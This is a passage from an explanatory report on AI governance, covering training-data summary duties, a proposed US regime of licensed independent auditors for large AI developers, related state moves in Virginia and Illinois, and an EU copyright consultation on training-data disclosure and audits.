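Better summaries would mainly help copyright holders and privacy regulators. They would show what data a developer used to train its model, but not whether anyone had checked the graders or investigated strange results. The summary requirement is also a test of how developers respond to a disclosure duty, and the leading companies waited for enforcement and then published little detail.

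### Proposals for stronger checks

In the US Congress, the proposed Great American AI Act would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations. Large developers would hire and pay these organisations to audit them, but an auditor that hid a fault could lose its licence. When DLA Piper described the proposal in July 2026, it was a discussion draft by two legislators, one from each party, and had no legal force. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. If Congress passed an equivalent audit law, Illinois could let developers comply with its own act by following the federal one.

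The EU has consulted on changes to copyright law that would make training data disclosures easier to check. Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026) lists record-keeping duties and independent audits among the options. Another option, linked to existing transparency duties, would write an adverse inference into law by presuming that a developer used the disputed content unless it can show otherwise. The consultation closed in November 2026, and the Commission has said that listing an option does not mean it prefers that option.
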